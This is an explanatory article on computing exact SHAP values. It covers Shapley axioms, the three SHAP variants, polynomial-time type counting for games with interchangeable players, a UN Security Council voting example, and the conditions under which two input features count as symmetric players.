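# Can symmetry make exact SHAP values tractable for models with exchangeable input features?

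## What are SHAP values, and why is computing them exactly expensive?

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It gives each input feature a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and some reference output, often the model's average. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the method in 2017. SHAP divides the difference among the features using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. To apply the Shapley value to a model, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, treat the features as the players, the model as the game, and the prediction as the payout.

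Applied literally, the rule requires a score for every subset of the features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, which is easily manageable, but a hundred features have more than 10^30.

### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a value function v that assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the players, called a coalition. The empty coalition has value zero by convention, and the other coalitions can have any values.

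Suppose player 1 owns a left glove and players 2 and 3 each own a right glove. A pair sells for 1 and a single glove for nothing. The value v(S) of a coalition S is then 1 for {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, and 0 for the other five coalitions. Now suppose the players arrive one at a time in a random order, and each is credited with the change in value they bring. When player i joins coalition S, this change is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), called the player's marginal contribution. A player's Shapley value is their average marginal contribution over all n! orderings of the n players.

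Three players can arrive in six orders. Player 2 completes the pair in the order 1, 2, 3, and player 3 completes it in the order 1, 3, 2. In the other four orders, a right glove is already there when player 1 arrives, so player 1 completes the pair. Player 1 therefore receives 4/6 = 2/3, and the other two receive 1/6 each. *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) obtains the same value for player 1 by the same count.

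Many orderings put the same coalition in front of player i, so it is enough to go through coalitions and weight each by the number of orderings that produce it. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, then comes i, and the rest can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. This gives the usual formula:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all coalitions S that do not contain i.

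Shapley arrived at the formula from four axioms, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state in the setting of machine learning:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), the value of the coalition of all players. If the empty coalition is not worth zero, they add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two players i and j receive the same share if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S containing neither. Such players are symmetric.
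- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of other games, each player's share is the same weighted sum of the shares in those games.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. To prove this, take the simple games u_T, in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of a set T and 0 otherwise. By the null-player axiom, players outside T get nothing, and by symmetry and efficiency, the members of T split the 1 equally. Every game is a weighted sum of these simple games, so linearity determines the shares in every game. For example, the glove game is u_{1,2} + u_{1,3} − u_{1,2,3}, which gives player 1 a share of 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 and player 2 a share of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, as before. This method doesn't avoid the exponential work in general, since a game with n players can need 2^n − 1 simple games.

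### From a prediction to a game

To apply the rule to a model f and an input x, we must decide what the model outputs when only the features in S are known. Most models accept only complete inputs, so the missing features need values. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) defines three common choices.

In baseline SHAP, the value v(S) is f(x_S; z_rest), the model's output when the features in S take their values from x and the others take theirs from one fixed reference input z.

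Interventional SHAP draws z at random from a background distribution, in practice often a sample of the training data, and averages the model's output: v(S) = E[f(x_S; z_rest)]. The draw doesn't depend on the known values, so the resulting input can combine feature values that never occur together in the data.

Conditional SHAP also averages over the data, but only over inputs that match x on the known features: v(S) = E[f(Z) | Z_S = x_S], where Z is a random input from the data distribution.

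In all three, v(N) is the prediction f(x). The value v(∅) is f(z) for baseline SHAP and the average output for the other two, so it is usually not zero. This is not a problem because the formula uses only differences between values of v.

If the features are independent, interventional and conditional SHAP agree, because knowing some features doesn't change the distribution of the others. If the features are dependent, the two can differ widely, as a small example worked out here from the definitions shows. A lender's model approves an application (output 1) if the applicant has a salary and also has either an employer's letter or a guarantor; otherwise it declines (output 0). The applicant has all three. Half of past applicants had a salary, and those same applicants and no others had an employer's letter. Half had a guarantor, independently of the other two features. For baseline SHAP,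 the reference input is an applicant who has none of the three.

| | v(salary alone) | Salary | Letter | Guarantor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Interventional | 3/4 | 5/12 | 1/24 | 1/24 | 1/2 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

The first row is the glove game again, with the salary as the left glove. In the second row, a known salary is paired with randomly drawn values for the letter and guarantor, and at least one of the two is present three times in four. In the third row, a known salary implies a letter, so approval is already certain. The guarantor gets no credit because, in this population, it never changes the decision. Only the conditional version gives the letter and the guarantor different credit. This difference comes from the data, because the model uses both in exactly the same way.

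Researchers still debate which version is right, as Olsen and colleagues note. A computational drawback of conditional SHAP is that all those conditional averages must be estimated first. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, two widely used algorithms, typically compute the interventional version. By linearity, interventional SHAP values are the averages of the baseline SHAP values over the background inputs, so a background sample of 100 rows amounts to 100 baseline games on the same features.

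### Where the cost comes from

The formula has another form that shows more clearly where the work lies. In a random ordering, player i is equally likely to have 0, 1, 2 or any other number of predecessors up to n − 1. Once that number k is fixed, every set of k other players is equally likely to be the set of predecessors. So the Shapley value is a plain average over coalition sizes:

φ_i = (1/n) Σ_k [ average of v(S ∪ {i}) − average of v(S) ], for k = 0, …, n − 1,

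where both averages run over all coalitions S of size k that do not contain i. For player 1 in the glove game the differences at sizes 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 1, and their average is again 2/3.

*Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) separates the coalitions with i from those without i in the same way, and groups them by size, to estimate the Shapley value from random samples. An exact calculation needs only 2n averages per player. Combining them takes almost no time, so nearly all the computation goes into the averages themselves. With 100 players, the average over coalitions of size 50 that leave out a given player has about 5 × 10^28 terms.

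If v is a black box, computing φ_i exactly requires evaluating v on every coalition. Each coalition has a nonzero weight in the formula for φ_i, positive if it contains i and negative if it does not, so changing the value of one coalition alone changes φ_i. A method that skips a coalition will therefore be wrong for some game, unless it has other information about the skipped value. This argument does not depend on any unproved assumption about computation.

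With 20 features there are 2^20 coalitions, about a million. A model that takes a millisecond per input would need about 17 minutes for one baseline explanation, and 100 times as long for an interventional explanation with 100 background rows. With 100 features there are 2^100 coalitions, about 1.3 × 10^30, and a computer that scored a billion coalitions per second would need 40 trillion years. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of exact evaluation at around 20 features.

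The open-source SHAP library includes an explainer that enumerates the coalitions. Its documentation, in *Exact explainer*, gives the complexity as O(2^M) for M features, so the work roughly doubles with each added feature. The explainer uses a Gray code to order the coalitions so that each differs from the one before by a single feature. This can save some calls to the model but doesn't reduce the number of coalitions. According to the tool's reference page in SHAP, it works well with fewer than about 15 features "that vary from the background". If a feature has the same value in x as in every background row, filling it in from the background changes nothing. It is then a null player, so its SHAP value is zero and no enumeration is needed to find it.

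Anything cheaper has to use some knowledge of v, and the coalition-size form suggests two places to look for it.

One possibility is that v takes few distinct values, in a pattern known in advance. Suppose the lender's model requires a salary and at least one of 99 interchangeable guarantors, again with an empty application as the reference. There are 2^100 coalitions, but the value of each depends only on whether it includes the salary and how many guarantors it includes. That leaves 2 × 100 = 200 cases to score, and simple counting gives the number of coalitions in each. When a game has a fixed number of kinds of interchangeable players, this counting takes polynomial time.

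The other possibility is that the values all differ but their averages have a shortcut. Let each player j contribute a fixed amount a_j, and let v(S) be the sum of the amounts in S. With suitable amounts, no two of the 2^n coalitions have the same value. Yet the average over coalitions of size k without player i is k times the mean amount of the other players, and adding i raises it by a_i at every size. So φ_i = a_i, which we can find without listing any coalitions. No two players in this game need be symmetric, so a search for interchangeable players would find nothing to exploit, even though the SHAP values are trivial to compute.

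### Terms for symmetry and for hardness

"Symmetry" can refer to the data or to the model. Features are exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint distribution, so that (X_1, …, X_n) has the same distribution as (X_π(1), …, X_π(n)) for every permutation π. Independent and identically distributed features are a special case, but exchangeable features can also depend on each other. For example, each card in a hand dealt from a well-shuffled deck is equally likely to be the ace of spades, but if the first card is that ace, the second cannot be.

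A model is permutation-invariant, or symmetric, if reordering its inputs never changes its output. Models that add up their inputs, take their maximum, or count how many exceed a threshold are all symmetric. The lender's model is not, because it treats a salary differently from a guarantor; it is invariant only under a swap of the letter and the guarantor. Neither kind of invariance depends on the particular input x. Whether two players are symmetric does depend on the values in x, because symmetric players are defined through v, and every version of v(S) above depends on x.

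An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. For SHAP, the input includes a description of the model, the values in x, and the reference input or background distribution. A problem is considered tractable if a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. Such an algorithm can still be too slow in practice, since n^10 steps are already out of reach for n = 100, but the definition separates methods that might work on large inputs from plain enumeration.

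The standard evidence that no such algorithm exists is a proof that the problem is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P hard"), meaning at least as hard as counting the ways to set a logical formula's variables to true or false that make the whole formula true. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, notes that nobody knows whether polynomial-time algorithms exist for such counting problems. Few researchers expect any. Computing SHAP values can require this kind of counting even in simple settings. If a model answers yes or no and the background consists of n independent fair coin flips, then v(∅) is the number of inputs with the answer yes, divided by 2^n. So in addition to there being too many coalitions, the value of even one can be infeasible to compute. Marzouk and colleagues list #P-hardness results for several combinations of model and distribution,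 including classifiers built from many decision trees, even with independent features.

A polynomial-time method for a #P-hard problem could also decide whether a formula has any solution, which would prove P = NP. That question is still open, as Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), so #P-hardness is still a reason to think that no such method exists. Many claims that exponential time is unavoidable relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but it can no longer support them because OpenAI refuted it in October 2026.

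The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-variable clauses has a solution, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The new algorithm, described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), beats that bound and even counts the solutions, but its running time is still far above any polynomial. It also doesn't speed up any actual computation. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

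## How does symmetry make exact Shapley values cheap in a cooperative game?

The lender's model with one salary and 99 interchangeable guarantors has 2^100 coalitions but only 200 cases to score, because a coalition's value depends only on how many players of each type it contains. This property of the game accounts for almost all of the saving. The symmetry axiom, which is also about interchangeable players, contributes very little.

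### Equal shares and equal values

The symmetry axiom is a rule about shares. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik (1954) applied the Shapley value to voting and described the axiom as "equal power indices for members in equal positions under the rules".

This saves repeated work. Once we have one guarantor's share, we have the shares of the other 98, and by efficiency the salary gets whatever is left over. In general, a game with m types needs m − 1 separate computations instead of n, which cuts the work for the lender's model roughly a hundredfold. But a computation with the general formula still goes through every coalition of the other players, so the work still grows exponentially with the number of players. For the lender's model there are 2^99 of these coalitions, about 6 × 10^29.

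The one exception is a game in which all n players are symmetric. Each receives (v(N) − v(∅))/n, and we don't need the value of any other coalition.

Players can also receive equal shares when no two of them are symmetric, and then symmetry doesn't reduce the computation in this way. Suppose five people, numbered in order, sit at a round table, and a coalition is worth the number of neighbouring pairs in it. The full group has five such pairs and the game looks the same from every seat, so each person receives 5/5 = 1. But persons 1 and 2, who sit side by side, are not symmetric, because person 2 adds a pair to a coalition containing only person 3 and person 1 doesn't. Persons 1 and 3, who have one seat between them, are not symmetric either, because person 3 adds a pair to a coalition containing only person 4 and person 1 doesn't. Any other two people sit in one of these two arrangements,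 so the same argument applies to them.

Here the number of members doesn't determine a coalition's value, since two people are worth 1 if they are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Rotating the table turns some coalitions into others of equal value, but n seats allow only n rotations, so at least 2^n/n groups of coalitions remain. With 100 seats, that is more than 10^28. An exponential reduction in the number of groups needs the stricter condition in the definition of symmetric players, that i and j can trade places while everyone else stays put.

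### Why the profile determines the value

For types to make sense, symmetry has to carry over from one pair of players to the next. Suppose i is symmetric to j, and j to k. If a coalition S contains none of the three, then v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S ∪ {k}). If it already contains j, write it as R ∪ {j}. Replacing j with k, and then i with j, gives

v(R ∪ {i, j}) = v(R ∪ {i, k}) = v(R ∪ {j, k}).

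So i and k are symmetric too, and the players divide into m types that don't overlap. Let n_j be the number of players of type j. The profile of a coalition is the list s = (s_1, …, s_m), where s_j is the number of players of type j in the coalition.

Two coalitions with the same profile have the same value. *Hard and Easy k-Typed Compact Coalitional Games* (Greco, Malizia and colleagues, 2012) credits this fact to *On agent types in coalition formation problems* (Shrot, Aumann and Kraus, 2010), which introduced types to make hard coalition problems easier. We can prove this equality by swapping players one at a time.

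If two different coalitions S and T have the same profile, they have the same size, so some player a is in S but not in T. They also contain equally many players of a's type, so T must have a player b of that type who is not in S. The other members of S include neither a nor b, so by the definition of symmetric players, replacing a with b in S leaves its value unchanged. The swap also preserves the profile and gives S one more member in common with T. Repeating this turns S into T after at most |S| swaps, so the two coalitions have the same value. In the lender's game, for example, two swaps turn the salary with guarantors 1 and 2 into the salary with guarantors 8 and 9.

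Conversely, if v depends only on the profile, then two players of the same type are symmetric, because adding either one to a given coalition produces the same profile and hence the same value.

We can therefore write w(s) for the value of every coalition with profile s, and find it by scoring a single representative. Greco and colleagues put the players in a fixed order and take the first s_j of each type. Since s_j can be anything from 0 to n_j, the number of profiles is

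(n_1 + 1) × (n_2 + 1) × … × (n_m + 1).

For the lender's model this is 2 × 100 = 200.

### The type-counting formula

Regrouping the general formula by profile now gives the Shapley value. Take a player i of type t, and consider all the coalitions without i that have profile s. Let k = s_1 + … + s_m be their size. They all have the weight k!(n − k − 1)!/n!, and player i adds the same amount to each of them, w(s + e_t) − w(s), where s + e_t stands for s with one more player of type t. It remains only to count these coalitions:

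φ_i = Σ_s [ C(n_t − 1, s_t) × Π_{j≠t} C(n_j, s_j) ] × [ k! (n − k − 1)! / n! ] × [ w(s + e_t) − w(s) ].

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For each type j other than i's own, there are C(n_j, s_j) ways to choose s_j of its n_j players for the coalition. For i's own type t, only n_t − 1 players are available because i has yet to join, so the factor is C(n_t − 1, s_t). The choices for different types are independent, so the factors multiply. The sum runs over s_t from 0 to n_t − 1 and over every other s_j from 0 to n_j. The counts for all these profiles add up to 2^(n−1), the number of coalitions without i, so the formula includes every such coalition and is exact.

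The count multiplied by the weight is the probability that, in a random ordering, the players ahead of i have profile s. As before, the number k of players ahead of i is equally likely to be any value from 0 to n − 1. Once k is fixed, those players are a random draw of k from the other n − 1, so the profile is distributed like the number of cards of each suit in a hand of k cards, with player types as suits.

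In the lender's model, exactly k guarantors come before the salary in a random ordering with probability 1/100, for each k from 0 to 99. The salary completes the application unless k = 0, so its share is 99/100. A guarantor completes it only when the salary alone comes before that guarantor. That coalition has weight 1! × 98!/100! = 1/9,900, which is each guarantor's share, so the 99 guarantors together receive the remaining 1/100.

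Shrot and colleagues proved that the Shapley value can be computed in polynomial time when the number of types is fixed. An algorithm scores one coalition from each profile, stores the results, and evaluates the sum once per type. There are at most (n + 1)^m profiles, and the factorials have few enough digits that the arithmetic also takes polynomial time.

The result requires that we can compute v for a single coalition in polynomial time and that we know the players' types. Type counting reduces the number of evaluations but not the time each one takes, which in SHAP can itself be prohibitive. Finding the types can be intractable even when v is easy to compute, as Greco and colleagues show.

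Ueda, Kitaki and colleagues (2011), in *Concise Characteristic Function Representations in Coalitional Games Based on Agent Types*, assume that whoever describes the game already knows of some interchangeable players and writes v directly as a table indexed by profile. This avoids the first step in Shrot and colleagues' approach, which is to identify the types from a game given in some compact form. With t types, the table needs O(n^t) entries. Ueda (2012), in *Reformulation of Cooperative Game Theory based on Concise Representation Scheme*, also lists O(n^t) as the time to compute the Shapley value from the table. If the description instead consists of |R| rules that each add an amount when certain players are present and others absent, the time bound rises to O(|R| × n^(2t)).

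The person describing the game doesn't need to know every symmetry. If they split a true type in two, the value still depends only on the finer profile, so the formula still gives the right answer but takes longer. Merging two types that differ is an error, because the table then has only one entry for coalitions that can have different values.

### The UN Security Council

The Security Council has five permanent members and ten others. Under the United Nations' *Voting System*, a resolution on a substantive matter needs nine votes in favour and fails if any permanent member votes against it. We can model this as a game in which the countries are players and a coalition has value 1 if its members can pass a resolution when everyone else votes against it, and 0 otherwise. A winning coalition therefore contains all five permanent members and at least four of the others. A member's Shapley value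 is the probability that it turns a losing coalition into a winning one when the countries join in random order.

There are 2^15 = 32,768 coalitions but only 6 × 11 = 66 profiles. Write a profile as (permanent members, other members).

One of the ten others makes the difference only by joining a coalition with profile (5, 3), which has all the permanent members and is one vote short. The five permanent members can be chosen in C(5, 5) = 1 way, and the three others in C(9, 3) = 84 ways, since the joining country is not among them. The coalition has eight members, and six countries come after the one that joins, so the share is

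C(9, 3) × 8! × 6!/15! = 84/45,045 ≈ 0.00186.

By efficiency, the five permanent members divide the rest equally: (1 − 10 × 84/45,045)/5 ≈ 0.1963 each. The type-counting formula gives the same number directly. A permanent member makes the difference when the other four are present along with at least four of the ten others, so the sum has seven nonzero terms:

| Other members already present | Coalitions | Weight of each | Contribution to the share |
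|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 210 | 1/45,045 | 0.00466 |
| 5 | 252 | 1/30,030 | 0.00839 |
| 6 | 210 | 1/15,015 | 0.01399 |
| 7 | 120 | 1/5,460 | 0.02198 |
| 8 | 45 | 1/1,365 | 0.03297 |
| 9 | 10 | 1/210 | 0.04762 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/15 | 0.06667 |

The seven rows represent 848 coalitions that plain enumeration would have to find one by one. The single coalition in the last row contributes more than the 672 coalitions in the first three rows combined, because every coalition size has the same total weight, however few coalitions are of that size.

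A permanent member's share is about 105 times a non-permanent member's, and the five permanent members together hold just over 98 percent of the total. These figures apply to a council whose members can only vote for or against. In the real council, a permanent member can also abstain without blocking a resolution.

### How the saving fades as types multiply

With 15 players and two types, symmetry helps but is hardly necessary, since a computer can go through all 32,768 coalitions in moments. With 100 players, the calculation is feasible only if symmetry reduces the number of evaluations enough, which depends heavily on the number of types. The table divides 100 players into m types of equal size and again assumes that each evaluation takes a millisecond.

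| Types (m) | Players per type | Profiles | Time to score them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 | 50 | 51^2 = 2,601 | 2.6 seconds |
| 5 | 20 | 21^5 ≈ 4.1 million | 68 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 11^10 ≈ 2.6 × 10^10 | 300 days |
| 20 | 5 | 6^20 ≈ 3.7 × 10^15 | 116,000 years |
| 100 | 1 | 2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^19 years |

In the last row, every player is its own type, so each profile contains exactly one coalition and type counting is the same as enumerating every coalition.

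With m types of equal size, the number of profiles is (n/m + 1)^m, which for a fixed m grows polynomially, like n^m. Doubling the number of players then multiplies the work by at most 2^m, which is 4 for two types and about 1,000 for ten. If new players bring new types, the exponent grows too, and no fixed power of n bounds the number of profiles. With two players per type, there are 3^(n/2) profiles, or about 1.73^n, which is fewer than 2^n but still exponential. So the theorem of Shrot and colleagues covers a family of games in which m stays below some fixed limit, but it does not guarantee fast computation when that limit is ten.

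For a given number of types m, the number of profiles is largest when the types are equal in size. If 91 of the 100 players are interchangeable and the other nine match nobody, there are again ten types, but only 92 × 2^9 = 47,104 profiles, which take 47 seconds to score. Each unmatched player doubles the count, so with one large type the method stays polynomial in n as long as the number of unmatched players grows no faster than the logarithm of n, even if m grows with n.

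Null players can be left out of the computation, because removing one leaves everyone else's share unchanged (*Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries*, 2025). Any two null players are symmetric, so they share a type. If 100 players consist of two types of 30 players each, plus 40 null players, removing the null players reduces the number of profiles from 31 × 31 × 41 = 39,401 to 31 × 31 = 961.

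Could a cleverer method keep m out of the exponent? If v is a black box, hardly at all, even when the types are known. This follows from collecting all the terms of the type-counting formula that involve one particular w(s), a short calculation made here and not a published theorem. For a profile of size k between 1 and n − 1, the value w(s) enters the share of a type-t player with a weight equal to a positive number times

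n × s_t − k × n_t.

This weight is zero only when s_t/n_t = k/n, meaning the coalition contains the same fraction of type t as of all players. For any other profile, changing w(s) changes the share, so a method that skips w(s) will give the wrong share for some game. The empty and full coalitions always have nonzero weight.

A method that computes everyone's share can therefore skip only the profiles that contain the same fraction of every type, excluding the empty and full profiles. On the Security Council these are (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8), so 62 of the 66 values are needed. For ten types of ten players, a method can skip nine profiles out of 26 billion. When there is just one type, it can skip every profile except the empty and full ones, so it needs only v(∅) and v(N), which agrees with the equal split found earlier. A method can use fewer values only if it knows more about v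 than its types, such as the additive formula that made the SHAP values trivial in a game with no symmetric players.

### What representation theory adds

Economists have also studied these games. Hernández-Lamoneda and Sánchez-Sánchez (2015), in *Cooperative games with homogeneous groups of participants*, call them "groups' games" and derive explicit formulas for several standard ways of dividing the proceeds. The formulas are intended for games with too many players for the usual ones. Kiang (2026), in *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players*, examines the structure behind their result using representation theory, which studies how symmetries, such as relabelling the players, act on spaces of vectors.

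The basic method is to split data into parts that relabelling doesn't mix. In *Representation Theory of the Symmetric Group in Voting Theory and Game Theory*, Crisman and Orrison (2015) give the example of an election in which three candidates receive 13, 4 and 7 votes. They write this as (8, 8, 8) + (5, −4, −1), where the first part reflects how many people voted and the second shows how the candidates differ, which alone determines who wins.

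A game splits in a similar way, one coalition size at a time, into three parts:

- an average, the same for all coalitions of that size;
- an individual part, in which each player carries a fixed amount, positive or negative, and a coalition gets the sum of its members' amounts;
- a remainder, made up of patterns among pairs and larger groups that no sum of individual amounts can reproduce.

Kiang takes this split from work by Hernández-Lamoneda, Juárez and Sánchez-Sánchez. The remainder has no effect on the Shapley value, or on any other linear rule whose shares don't depend on how we label the players.

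For example, in a market with four players, two each hold a left glove and two each hold a right glove. Of the six possible pairs of players, four are mixed, with one left and one right glove to sell, and are worth 1. The other two are same-handed and worth 0. The average is 2/3, so each mixed pair differs from it by 1/3 and each same-handed pair by −2/3. Each player belongs to two mixed pairs and one same-handed pair, whose differences add up to 2 × 1/3 − 2/3 = 0. The differences for the three pairs without that player also add up to 0. Replacing all six values with 2/3 would therefore leave every Shapley value unchanged.

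Kiang then counts how many numbers each part takes when the players come in m types. Such a game is described by one number per nonempty profile, since Kiang follows the game theory convention of fixing the empty coalition's value at zero. For the Security Council, that makes 65 numbers. The averages take n = 15 of them and the individual part takes (n − 1)(m − 1) = 14, which leaves 36 for the remainder. Kiang also proves that, with two types, the depth of the patterns in the remainder is at most the size of the smaller type, where depth is roughly the number of players whose joint presence a pattern depends on. Games with 15 players can in general have patterns of depth 7, but the limit for the Security Council is 5.

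This shows which features of a game affect the shares, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to find them. Kiang's running time is O(n^m), the same as for type counting. The limit on depth can't be the source of the saving either, because the Shapley value does not depend on the remainder in any game, with or without symmetric players. For the council, the averages and individual parts are only 29 numbers, but computing them still means combining the values of nearly all the profiles.

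Kiang's applications are voting in the Security Council and markets for complementary goods, such as chassis and engines, rather than machine-learning models. In both, the players' types are known from the description of the game, because the UN Charter names the permanent members and all engines are interchangeable. A model's input features have no such labels, and whether two of them are symmetric players can depend jointly on the model, the data and the particular input.

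## When do two input features count as symmetric players?

The lender's model treats an employer's letter and a guarantor identically, and the applicant in the example has both, yet conditional SHAP gave the letter 1/4 and the guarantor 0. Whether two features are symmetric players therefore depends on the data and the values in the input being explained, as well as on the model.

Features i and j are symmetric players at the input x if three conditions hold together:

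- The model condition: exchanging the values of i and j never changes the model's output, whatever those values are.
- The data condition: exchanging i and j leaves the background distribution unchanged. Baseline SHAP has only one reference input z, so there the condition is z_i = z_j.
- The value condition: x_i = x_j.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed the version with a single reference input as a requirement for any method of attributing a prediction to features. Under this requirement, two features should receive equal attributions if the model treats them alike and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference. When the reference input is random, its distribution must also be symmetric in the two features, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) note in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Both statements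 concern equal attributions, but type counting needs equal coalition values, v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}). The short proofs below derive this equality from the definitions of the three versions of SHAP.

### Why the conditions are enough

Let a be the common value of x_i and x_j, and let f(p, q, …) be the model's output when feature i is p and feature j is q.

In baseline SHAP, let a be the common value of x_i and x_j, and let b be the common value of z_i and z_j. Then v(S ∪ {i}) = f(a, b, …) and v(S ∪ {j}) = f(b, a, …). Every other feature has the same value in both inputs, taken from x if the feature is in S and from z otherwise. The two outputs are therefore equal by the model condition.

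In interventional SHAP, the missing feature gets a random value, so v(S ∪ {i}) = E[f(a, Z_j, …)] and v(S ∪ {j}) = E[f(Z_i, a, …)]. The model condition lets us rewrite the first average as E[f(Z_j, a, …)], which differs from the second only in having Z_j in place of Z_i. The two averages are equal because, by the data condition, Z_i and Z_j have the same joint distribution with the remaining features.

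In conditional SHAP, v(S ∪ {i}) = E[f(Z) | Z_S = x_S, Z_i = a]. Let Z′ be Z with the values of i and j exchanged. By the data condition, Z′ has the same distribution as Z, so putting Z′ in place of Z throughout doesn't change the result:

v(S ∪ {i}) = E[f(Z′) | Z′_S = x_S, Z′_i = a].

By the model condition, f(Z′) = f(Z). The exchange leaves the features in S unchanged, and Z′_i = Z_j. The right-hand side is therefore E[f(Z) | Z_S = x_S, Z_j = a], which is v(S ∪ {j}).

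The interventional proof uses less of the data condition than the conditional proof. It never uses Z_i and Z_j in the same expression, so it doesn't matter how the two features depend on each other. Suppose the background data are four equally common records, (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 0) and (1, 1). Each feature is 1 in half of the records, 0 in a quarter and 2 in a quarter, but the joint distribution is not symmetric, because (0, 1) occurs and (1, 0) does not. For the model f = z1 + z2 and the input (1, 1), the features are still symmetric players in interventional SHAP, and both receive 0. In conditional SHAP, knowing that feature 1 is 1 leaves the records (1, 2) and (1, 1), with an average output of 2.5, while knowing that feature 2 is 1 leaves (0, 1) and (1, 1), with an average of 1.5. The SHAP values are then 1/2 for feature 1 and −1/2 for feature 2.

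The data condition applies to the background used in the calculation, which is usually a sample. A sample from a symmetric distribution is rarely symmetric. For example, two independent columns of 100 fair coin flips have the same number of ones only about 6 percent of the time. The individual rows, however, don't have to be symmetric. With the background rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), the model z1 + z2 and the input (1, 1), the first row gives SHAP values of 1 and 0, and the second gives 0 and 1. The features are not symmetric players in either baseline game, but they are in the average of the two, where each receives 1/2.

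### What happens when one condition fails

Two binary features are enough to show that we can't simply drop any of the conditions. In the table, the features are independent, so interventional and conditional SHAP agree, and each feature has mean 1/2 unless noted otherwise. For two binary features, the data condition requires only equal means, because equal means make the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally likely. The players in a two-player game are symmetric exactly when v({1}) = v({2}).

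| Condition that fails | Model | Input | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | z1 + z2 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Model | z1 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/2, 0 |
| Data (means 0.5 and 0.9) | z1 + z2 | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5, 0.1 |
| Values | z1 + z2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/2, −1/2 |

Baseline SHAP behaves the same way. If the reference input is (0, 0) for the model and value failures and (0, 1) for the data failure, baseline SHAP assigns 1 to feature 1 and 0 to feature 2 in all three cases.

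Researchers disagree about whether the unequal values in the data case are a defect. Sundararajan and Najmi give a nearly identical example, with features that take the values 1 and 2, and count it as a failure of symmetry because the model and the input are both symmetric. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that a value far from its average should get more credit for moving the output away from its average. In the table, 90 percent of inputs have a 1 for feature 2, so that 1 does little to explain why the output is above 1.4. They also point out that the Shapley value's symmetry axiom still holds, because it applies to the game, which is asymmetric here. Whichever attribution is fairer, v({1}) and v({2}) differ, so type counting can't treat the two features as one type.

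The value condition is the easiest to overlook because it doesn't depend on how the model works or where the data come from. It can also make a large difference. For the model (z1 + z2)³ with reference input (0, 0), Sundararajan and Najmi find baseline SHAP values of 170 and 46 at the input (5, 1).

Without the value condition, two features would have to get equal credit whenever the model treats them alike. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, call this requirement strong symmetry and prove that no attribution method can satisfy it together with three others that baseline SHAP satisfies: features the model doesn't use get zero, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(z), and attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the attributions for each. Their counterexample is a model that counts how many of its two inputs are at least 0, with a reference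 input in which both are negative. This model is the sum of two models that each use a single feature. Each of these models must give all the credit to the feature it uses, so at the input (1, −1) the attributions for the sum are 1 and 0, whereas strong symmetry would require 1/2 for each.

### Symmetric players that don't meet the conditions

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, the model f = 2z1 + z2 gives its two features different weights, and their values differ in the input (1, 2). With the reference input (0, 0), however, v({1}) = v({2}) = 2, so the features are symmetric players and each has a SHAP value of 2.

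Here the units merely hide the symmetry. If we measure feature 1 in units half as large, so that u1 = 2z1, the model becomes u1 + z2, the input becomes (2, 2), and all three conditions hold. Recoding a feature doesn't change the value of any coalition, as long as different old values get different new ones and we adjust the model, the input and the data to match. So the conditions only need to hold in some encoding of the features. Recoding doesn't remove a real asymmetry, though. In the last row of the table, replacing z2 with u2 = 1 − z2 turns the input (1, 0) into (1, 1), but it also turns the model into z1 + 1 − u2, which no longer treats the features alike.

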